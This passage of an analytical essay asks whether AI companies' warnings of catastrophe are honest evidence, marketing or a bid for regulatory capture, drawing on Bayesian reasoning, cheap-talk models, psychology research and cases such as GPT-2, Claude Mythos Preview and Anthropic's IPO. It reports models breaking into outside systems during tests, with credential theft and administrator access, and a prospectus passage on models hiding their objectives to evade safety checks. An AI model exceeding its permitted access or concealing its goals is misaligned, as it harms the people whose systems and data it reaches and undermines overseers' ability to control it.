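The same rule applies to people who gain from reassuring others. Suppose an investor would call AI safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous. A listener who puts the chance of danger at 10% should lower it only to about 8.6% if the investor calls AI safe, but raise it to about 31% if the investor warns of danger. Warnings that leave the speaker worse off can be informative for much the same reason.

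Agreement among interested speakers may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If four experts who gained from warnings each decided independently to give one, the listener's estimate would rise to about 36%. If the four always acted together, the last three warnings would add nothing, and the estimate would stay at about 14%. The four labs that endorsed slower development in September 2026 spoke within hours of one another and have similar interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

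Most of the disagreement is about which probabilities to use. A warning from an AI company may make its product look powerful, but it may also lead to laws that restrict the product. People who think the first effect is much larger will expect the company to warn whether or not there is danger, so they will set the likelihood ratio close to 1. People who give more weight to the second effect will set it higher.

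Listeners are often unsure of a speaker's motives. Suppose a listener again puts the danger at 10%, and thinks an expert is equally likely to be disinterested or to be someone who would warn whether or not the danger was real. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger to only about 14%, but raise their suspicion that the expert would have warned regardless from 50% to about 87%. For a listener who starts with the same suspicion but puts the danger at 90%, the warning should raise that suspicion to only about 65%. People who already disagree about AI can therefore hear the same warning, reason correctly and disagree more about the speaker's motives than before.

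### What cheap talk can convey

In these examples the speaker's habits are fixed, but real speakers choose their words with listeners' responses in mind, and listeners know this. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a stake in the listener's decision can tell the listener when talking takes no money or effort and the listener cannot check what the adviser says, a situation economists call "cheap talk".

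Suppose danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows the level. The listener wants to match caution to the danger, while the adviser wants 10 points more caution. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance from what they want. An exact report would not be credible. If the listener believed it, the adviser would add 10 points. Once the listener learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add more.

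The adviser can credibly give a vaguer report, saying only whether the danger is below or above 30. The listener can then respond with the midpoint of that range, either 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40 points of caution, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser therefore prefers the lower response when the danger is below 30 and the higher one when it is above 30, and has no reason to lie.

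In general, an adviser can convey less information as the adviser's and listeners' interests move apart. An adviser who wanted only 1 extra point of caution could distinguish up to seven levels of danger in the report, while one who wanted 25 or more extra points could convey nothing. Communication can fail even when their interests are close. If listeners ignore everything an adviser says, the adviser has no reason to say anything informative, and the listeners are then right to ignore it.

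This result supports treating an AI company's warning as a rough sign that the danger is not small, without accepting the company's exact probability or date. But Crawford and Sobel's listener knows the direction and size of the adviser's bias, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about whether a company gains more from fear or from calm. The model also does not apply to some of what companies say, because listeners can check it.

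### Explanations that fit every behavior

Some arguments about motive fail because they would fit anything a company did. If the company warns about its models, an accuser can call the warning marketing, and if it says nothing, the accuser can say it is hiding the danger. Either accusation could be true of a particular company. But an accuser who would have made one or the other whatever the company did has learned nothing about its motives from its behavior.

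If a warning makes it more likely that a company is using fear to sell its products, then silence has to make that less likely. An accuser who treats both as proof is mistakenly using the suspicion as evidence for itself. The suspicion may still be correct, but it needs other evidence, such as internal documents.

People alarmed by AI can make the same mistake about investors. When an investor calls the danger small, they may say the investor is protecting a portfolio. When an investor admits a serious risk, they may say the danger must be so obvious that even investors cannot deny it. The admission may well be good evidence, as in the calculation above, but if it is, the reassurance must also be at least slight evidence that the danger is small.

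The "cynical reconstruals" in the subtitle of *No good deed goes unquestioned* are reinterpretations of good deeds as selfish, which let people keep believing in the power of self-interest. A company that gives up revenue for safety reasons is open to this kind of reinterpretation, since an observer can always say that it did so to improve its reputation.

An argument about someone's motives becomes testable when the person making it says in advance what would count against it. One version of the accusation that AI companies' warnings are marketing could explain both warnings and silence. According to this version, a company that wants to look powerful would talk about the strength of its future systems and keep quiet about embarrassing faults in its current products. If the company published those faults prominently, or kept warning after the warnings began to drive customers away, that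 would be evidence against this version of the accusation.

### How people judge other people's motives

To use the rule, a listener has to estimate how strongly self-interest affects what a speaker says. Psychologists have found that people often estimate this badly, and in several experiments the participants overestimated it.

Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two studies from an influential 1998 paper by Miller and Ratner, with 800 participants in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants gave their own views and estimated other people's. They overestimated how much payment would affect willingness to give blood by almost 0.6 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's opinion of smoking policies, by about 0.75 of a standard deviation in one country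 and 0.84 in the other. The smoking question is closer to the AI debate because it concerns how much people's personal stake in a policy affects their opinion of it.

Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad results they had produced jointly with others, and to guess how the others would divide it. On average, participants expected more bias in the others' answers than there was.

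People also overrate how much others care about money. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school admission test. Of these, 64% said they wanted to become lawyers because the law interested them or appealed to them intellectually. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were doing it for the money. The survey cannot show whether the respondents were too cynical about their peers or too flattering about themselves.

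Heath's first experiment could better separate the two. Heath asked 74 business students to rank eight motives for working, four of them external (pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager) and four internal, such as learning new things. The students then predicted how classmates, Citibank managers and Citibank customer service staff would rank the same motives. They put an external motive first 22% of the time for themselves, but predicted that 54% of the managers and 85% of the service staff would do so. Both predictions were well above the employees' actual answers. Students could win $10 for accurate predictions, and 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone shared their own motives, 62% would have won.

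The students predicted 32% for classmates, which was not significantly higher than their figure for themselves. Heath suggests that they could more easily see why a classmate's job in finance might be interesting than why work in a phone center might be. An outsider who knows an AI executive mainly from reports about the value of the executive's shares may likewise underrate the executive's curiosity or conviction. But Heath compared the predictions with what employees said about themselves, and some employees may have been reluctant to rank pay first. Self-interest may also have a stronger effect in AI, where the fortunes at stake are far larger than anything in these studies.

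Experiments on the "bias blind spot" suggest that people on each side of a dispute will notice the other side's interests more readily than their own. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including letting self-interest influence judgments about the greater good. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. Another 30 students rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, though by a smaller margin.

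Most students who were told about a bias did not recognize it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare their own character with that of other Stanford students, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people do this. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that the tendency had affected their own ratings, and 13% said they had been too modest. In another experiment, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence and received randomly assigned scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The students in those pairs rated the score's influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 and its influence on themselves at 3.57.

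Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of these experiments as part of a project with 969 participants. They found the blind spot again, with a gap of a full standard deviation, but FORRT's record of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Bias Blind Spot*. Participants in the newer study also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, than other people, which the original participants had not.

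Hostility between groups may add to the problem. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the two parties engaged in political conflict. Participants who rated their own party gave love of the party an average score of 4.47 and hatred of the other side 3.63. Those who rated the opposing party gave hatred 4.56 and love 3.53. They found the same pattern among Israelis and Palestinians, although Palestinians rated love and hate almost equally as motives for their own side. The paper calls this pattern a bias, meaning a tendency to answer in a certain way, so the results do not show which side's account of the motives was wrong.

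In their last study, Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 participants money for accurate answers about the opposing party. Participants who weren't offered money rated that party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those who were offered it rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70. People may therefore be able to explain their opponents' behavior more kindly than they usually do. But Heath reports that payment made little difference to the predictions about employees' motives. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants underestimated how trustworthy strangers were in an economic game, whether or not the researchers paid them for accuracy.

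*Why So Cynical?* suggests why such errors last. People who trust someone unreliable find out, painfully, that they were wrong, but those who refuse to trust someone reliable usually never learn of their mistake. A reader who dismisses an AI company's statements as advertising and stops following them won't find out how many turned out to be accurate.

People can also be too trusting. *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts* reviews research on both cynicism and naïveté, including a large literature on people who fail to think about others' self-interest. A listener who tried to avoid cynicism by ignoring a speaker's financial interest altogether would be naïve in this way.

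The experiments described here involved spouses, students, employees and political opponents, and none was about AI, so applying them to arguments about AI executives and their critics is an extrapolation. The blind spot seems the safest finding to extend, because it appeared for many kinds of bias and in several groups of people. The findings about money are less certain to apply to executives and investors whose stakes are unusually large.

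In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people state in the AI debate and made no claims about their motives. They used several AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. Of 9,182 pairs of arguments, 82% had contradictory conclusions. Where they could trace a disagreement to its roots, about 40% of those roots concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values.

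Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a guest's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But proof that either man was arguing out of self-interest would not show how quickly AI will improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

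## The charge that warnings are advertising

Companies rarely tell the public that their own products might kill everyone, but the heads of several AI companies have done so for years. Critics who make the advertising charge explain this by saying that the warnings are good for business. Their argument has three steps:

1. A product that could cause a catastrophe must be very powerful.
2. A reputation for power attracts investors, customers and press coverage.
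3. AI companies therefore warn of catastrophe.

The first step is sound for extinction, since an AI that could overcome every human effort to stop it must be extremely capable. It fails for dangers caused by a product's defects, such as a chatbot that invents drug doses. The second step is a factual claim about investors, customers and reporters. The third is harder to assess, because "therefore" can mean at least three things, and people who make the charge often don't distinguish them.

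### Intention, selection and effect

In the intention version of the charge, companies warn in order to sell. In the selection version, investors and reporters favor people who expect AI to become enormously powerful, so these people end up running the companies and appearing in the news. Many of them, in this version, are sincerely afraid. In the effect version, the warnings are sincere and happen to help sales.

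These versions weaken a warning to different degrees. The intention version can make it worthless as evidence, if the company would have given it whether or not the danger was real. The effect version weakens it much less, because the speaker would have given the same warning with nothing to sell. The selection version mainly weakens agreement among company heads as evidence. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI researchers expect a catastrophe and that investors back only those 10. Every company head would then expect a catastrophe, although 90% of researchers did not.

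The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World...*, argues that AI companies intend their warnings as advertising, because stories of escaping AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, likewise calls fear a marketing strategy that has worked "brilliantly". BBC Future attributed the same purpose to the companies in an April 2026 headline, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them".

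The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He was criticizing "When AI builds itself", a June 2026 Anthropic report about AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford warning in a slick report that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that companies that believe such warnings should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are exploiting the anxiety of millions to enrich a few stockholders.

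Only the second half of this dilemma is the advertising charge, though Newport's complaint that the publicity is "drenched in cynicism" suggests that he leans toward it. The dilemma also leaves out a position that many insiders hold, which is that a company may believe in the danger and keep building because it expects less careful rivals to build the same thing anyway. Ford could remove the danger by recalling its trucks, but if an AI company stopped work, its competitors' models would remain. The insiders' reasoning may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for a company that wants to keep earning, but someone who accepts it isn't pretending to be afraid.

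Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, holds the effect version of the charge. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he writes that doomsday talk is part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe they are buying something unprecedented, and that a customer may assume a technology able to end civilization can also deal with work email. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument about extinction in September 2026, had denied that such fears were a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising".

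Richard Seymour also grants that the people who give the warnings believe them. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that language models have no goals of their own, so they could not start plotting to protect such goals from human interference. This argument about the danger itself does not depend on anyone's motives.

None of these writers sets out the selection version in full, but Seymour's history of OpenAI comes close. He writes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding the company in 2015, and that early investors such as Elon Musk constantly promoted that fear. In a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be kept from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email shows that Altman raised the subject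 in private as well as in public. But he was writing to a rich man who had called AI an existential threat seven months earlier, so it may also show how alarm helped a founder find money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had warned about extinction from AI for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics often cite OpenAI's GPT-2 as the original example of a company advertising a model by calling it dangerous. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, on February 14, 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company wrote that people could use such a model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but it did not warn of extinction.

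OpenAI published a research paper, samples of its model's writing and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. Newspapers turned the decision into a story about a text generator that might be too dangerous to release.

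The company then released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy in August and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also described a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version it released in August.

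The feared wave of misuse did not arrive in 2019. OpenAI's caution can't explain much of this, because anyone could use the students' copy for the last two months or so that OpenAI withheld its model. The kind of misuse OpenAI had described came later, with better models. In May 2024 the company announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its services, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. OpenAI seems to have been wrong about the 2019 model but roughly right about where the technology was going.

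It is harder to say whether the warning was advertising. OpenAI had no customers in February 2019, because it did not launch a commercial product until June 2020. But it did need money. It created a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. That sequence fits the claim that OpenAI intended the warning as advertising, but GPT-2's samples, such as its fluent report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, could have impressed investors who had never heard the warning.

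A later episode is better evidence that a company made a model sound more frightening than it was. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's abilities and faults, described how the model got a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions humans had used to help the model. The article suggests a commercial reason, calling such stories perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission gave readers an exaggerated picture, but it could have been the result of careless writing.

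### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was more specific than OpenAI's about GPT-2. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card*, dated April 7, 2026, that Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws a program's makers do not yet know about, without human help. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of these flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system. Once outsiders have the details of such flaws, they can check whether they exist.

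Anthropic decided not to sell general access to Mythos. Instead, it offered the model to selected organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and restricted its use to cybersecurity. The company called this arrangement Project Glasswing. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

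Much of the system card would be of little use in a campaign to frighten people. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" and described Mythos as the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended. It warned that its methods might not be enough for much more advanced systems. In a footnote, it added that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. A critic could take this to mean that Anthropic restricted the model to attract attention, while a defender could answer that the company gave up sales it was free to make.

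Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before allowing widespread use inside the company, a step it had never taken before. That use began on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders know of the review only because Anthropic told them, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly good evidence of real concern.

Altman called the launch "fear-based marketing". In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compares Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, announces that it is about to fall on people's heads, and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million. The usual argument is that warnings of danger make the product look powerful. In Altman's analogy, they also create demand for a remedy from the company that issued them. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. He also runs Anthropic's closest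 competitor, and Olson quotes his own 2023 statement, "We face existential risk".

His comparison fits some of the facts poorly. Anthropic was giving partners credits worth about as much as the imaginary shelter, so at first it was partly paying for its customers' protection. Free credits can still be good business, since a bank that builds its security work around a model will probably keep paying for it. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. He was not one of the trusted partners, so the restriction kept him from using the model.

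On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The interval was nine weeks, compared with nearly nine months for GPT-2. Anyone who thinks the April warning was a stunt will find this suspicious, though Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards block hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, a companion model with some of these safeguards removed. Outsiders could not easily tell whether developing the new safeguards had really required nine weeks.

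Later disclosures made the warning about hacking more plausible. Anthropic told investors in October that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents show real hacking ability, but also that Anthropic failed to contain its own tests, an awkward admission for a company that markets its AI as careful.

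TechCrunch reporters disagreed about how to read such admissions. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of their discussion, describes Kirsten Korosec's view that stories of models breaking their limits may show off a company's abilities without anyone planning it. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents suggested that some companies had not fully mastered their models, and did not look like carefully packaged publicity.

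### What investors said and did

Investors are the audience that matters most to the second step of the argument. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published the views of several people who follow AI companies professionally. Naveen Sarma, an S&P analyst, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Whether a company might end civilization did not usually come up in his meetings.

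Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger might even help AI companies. If AI models are a serious threat, spending on AI is no longer optional for companies and governments, because they need it to defend themselves. Singh added that a company wants this kind of attention while it is presenting its shares to investors.

His argument about compulsory spending explains warnings about hacking much better than it explains Anthropic's talk of human extinction. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers can buy an AI system to look for holes in its software. No company sells protection against an AI that would kill everyone, and buying more AI could hasten that outcome. Olson observes that AI executives have moved from talk of threats to civilization toward other dangers, and the warning about Mythos was the kind that creates customers.

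Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinion was "all over the map", and that some investors feared that doom talk could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about ordinary failures with financial consequences. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

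The warnings soon caused problems for Anthropic. On October 14 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked the company to pause its sale of shares, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026). He listed the warnings by Coxon and Dario Amodei and argued that a company calling for slower AI should be as cautious about going public. His office oversees pension funds worth more than $325 billion, although only about $7 million of that was indirectly invested in Anthropic. In August the technology investor Gavin Baker had accused Amodei of feeding American hostility to AI and opposition to data centers. Amodei agreed that public hostility was a serious problem but blamed it on a lack of trust in the industry.

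Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This shows that a company can warn of extinction and still attract investors. It does not show that the warnings raised the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

The company's value before the sale is also hard to credit to the warning. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, a month after the Mythos warning, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in early June that it might go public at more than $1 trillion. But Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Mythos had also scored far above the company's previous best model on many tests. Those scores and Anthropic's revenue could have persuaded buyers without a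 warning.

Share prices can also fall when alarm about AI might lead to new laws. They fell after the November 2026 elections raised fears of an AI slowdown, which suggests that investors dislike restrictions even if they don't mind frightening talk. A warning may be good for a company if people admire it without acting on it, but could be very expensive if it persuades legislators.

### How Anthropic described the danger to investors

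A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus listing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's included the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the risk section took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (about 28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) in SpaceX's prospectus.

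*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the more specific passages. Anthropic wrote that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It acknowledged that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were aligned might decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophic AI accident.

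Much of this language presents danger to the world as a risk to the business. Anthropic wrote that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, and listed safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation among the possible results. Mills points out that the company tied its success to having the best models, which could conflict with its safety practices. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described a draft in which Anthropic also admitted that the financial return on its safety work was unclear. That admission would have given investors little support for the view that the warnings were a sales technique.

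In their letter to prospective shareholders, by contrast, the founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. This presents the danger as a reason to choose Anthropic, which is close to the second half of Altman's complaint.

The risk section is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. A company can face lawsuits for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus but has little to fear from including a remote one, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have recommended some of this language whatever the founders believed. The filing does count against the suspicion that Anthropic frightens the public while quietly telling investors there is nothing to worry about, because it repeats the warning to investors.

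### Four replies to the charge

People who reject the advertising charge often point out that the fears are older than the companies. The press record confirms this, which refutes the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the charge, because a company can use an old fear for a new purpose, and investors can pick founders who already hold it.

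People who reject the charge also argue that if fear sold AI, every AI business would use it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Nvidia's value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes Zuckerberg inviting Elon Musk to dinner in 2014. Zuckerberg hoped to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Zuckerberg's would do the world harm.

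The comparison has limits. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that issue the warnings, so it would gain from any investment the warnings attracted without issuing any itself. Meta could pay for its AI research with advertising revenue and did not need investors to fund it. Warnings might also help only a company that customers already regard as careful, in which case its rivals would have good reason not to copy it. A fairer comparison is with companies that sell similar models. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek have attracted users and investors without making extinction part of their public message, which shows that a model developer can do without such warnings, but not whether Anthropic would have done worse without them.

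Another reply is that almost no industry advertises that its product may kill the buyer. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades disputing evidence of harm, as one would expect if admitting danger drove customers away. But the danger AI companies usually describe would fall on everyone, including people who had never bought anything, so a customer gains no safety by refusing to buy. Such a warning therefore hurts sales less than a warning on a cigarette packet.

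Anthropic used fear in a commercial it showed during a World Cup quarterfinal in July 2026, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. The commercial opened with a burning house. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if people needed to, and then a cemetery with hundreds of headstones appeared. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. The commercial is the clearest evidence for the version of the charge that alleges intent, because companies buy television time deliberately. But it promoted Anthropic's trustworthiness more than the strength of its models. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so fear does not seem to be the industry's usual way of selling.

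The last reply is that if warnings were meant to raise money, they should become louder when companies are raising it. Amodei and Altman instead became more hopeful in public as their companies became more valuable. In October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about how much good AI could do. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when he ran one of the world's most sought-after startups, he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct.

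The events of 2026 fit this reply less well. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Amodei's September call for a slowdown came a little over two months before Anthropic sold shares, but his November 30 proposal came after the sale, when the company already had the money.

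These coincidences prove little in either direction. By 2026 the companies were raising money, releasing models and giving warnings so often that almost any warning would fall close to some financial event. Executives also keep an interest in the share price after selling shares. A useful test would be to define "warning" in advance, list every warning and funding round over several years, and check whether they fall closer together than chance would explain.

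### Evidence that would separate the versions

The three versions make different predictions, and some of the evidence that would test them is within reach.

| Version | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Internal messages that plan a warning as publicity | Warnings that continue after the company learns they are costing it money |
| Selection | Investors or reporters preferring alarmed people to equally qualified calm ones | Calm founders who raise as much money and get as much coverage |
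| Effect | Customers or investors who value a product more after reading a warning | No change in what they would pay, or a fall |

The claim about the effect of warnings is the easiest to test. Researchers could give business customers the same description of an AI product, add a warning about catastrophe for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone what they would pay. They could run the same test on investors, using a company's accounts instead of a product description. Warnings about hacking and extinction would be worth testing separately, since customers can buy protection only against hacking.

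Analysts can now run a second test by comparing how Anthropic's shares move after a warning with how the wider market moves. They would have to allow for other news, because companies often announce a danger and an impressive new ability on the same day. They would also have to separate warnings from requests for regulation, since Amodei's proposal of November 30 combined the two. Even a clear rise after every warning would support only the effect version of the charge, that warnings work as advertising whether or not companies intend them to.

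Evidence about intention has to come from inside the companies. Lawsuits and former employees may reveal more messages like Altman's 2015 email, and those written to colleagues would be the most informative because they aren't meant to impress investors. For now, the commercial shows that Anthropic's marketing has used fear on purpose, and Singh's remarks make it plausible that some warnings help sales. Neither shows that the company's warnings about extinction began as marketing, and the history of the fears makes that unlikely. The versions of the charge about effect and selection have better support.

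## The charge that warnings are a bid for protective regulation

A company can profit from a warning that doesn't help it sell anything if the warning leads to a law that favors the company. For the charge to hold, large AI companies must want new rules, the rules must hurt smaller competitors more than the large companies, and the large companies must be issuing warnings partly to get those rules. Readers can check the first two points against bills and letters to legislators, but there is less evidence on the third, which concerns motive.

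### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of the idea of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, help with fixing prices, measures against substitute products, or control over who may enter the market. Stigler's example of control over entry was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since the board was created in 1938.

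The theory depends on who has a reason to lobby. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to each of five companies and cost each customer only a few dollars a year, so the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly any customers will read the proposed law. Stigler tested this idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

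AI fits the theory well, since a few companies could gain enormously from keeping competitors out. But investors in AI startups are also few, rich and well organized, so the theory predicts that they will lobby too.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how two groups can favor the same law for different reasons. His example was the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in some American communities. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. A politician could vote for the law, cite the Baptists and please both groups, and the groups never had to meet.

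In Yandle's example, Baptists can sincerely support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, and the ban can reduce drinking, even though bootleggers profit from it. The example also suggests a way to tell the two groups apart, since only the Baptists would welcome extra police to catch people selling liquor on Sundays. Which details of a rule people support can therefore reveal more about their motives than whether they support the rule in general.

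Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people allege capture too easily. They wanted an accuser to show that a rule departs from the public interest and serves the industry, and that the industry intended and worked for that result. Carpenter also described "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them instead of using rules to keep competitors out. People who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean that the companies are using rules against competitors. The two kinds of capture can call for opposite remedies.

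### The charge as Andreessen, Ng and Sacks make it

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI will cause disaster without new restrictions. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI sellers and protected it from startups and open-source software. He argued that bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest banks grew larger. This argument is about the effects of laws, so it can be correct even if the danger is real.

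Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online education company Coursera, listed regulatory capture among the incentives for spreading fear of AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those who release their models openly. He added that some people might hope to sell compliance services. But he also cautioned that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

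David Sacks has been less reluctant to name a culprit. He has accused Anthropic repeatedly, and his reasons have changed with the rules under discussion:

- In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging startups.
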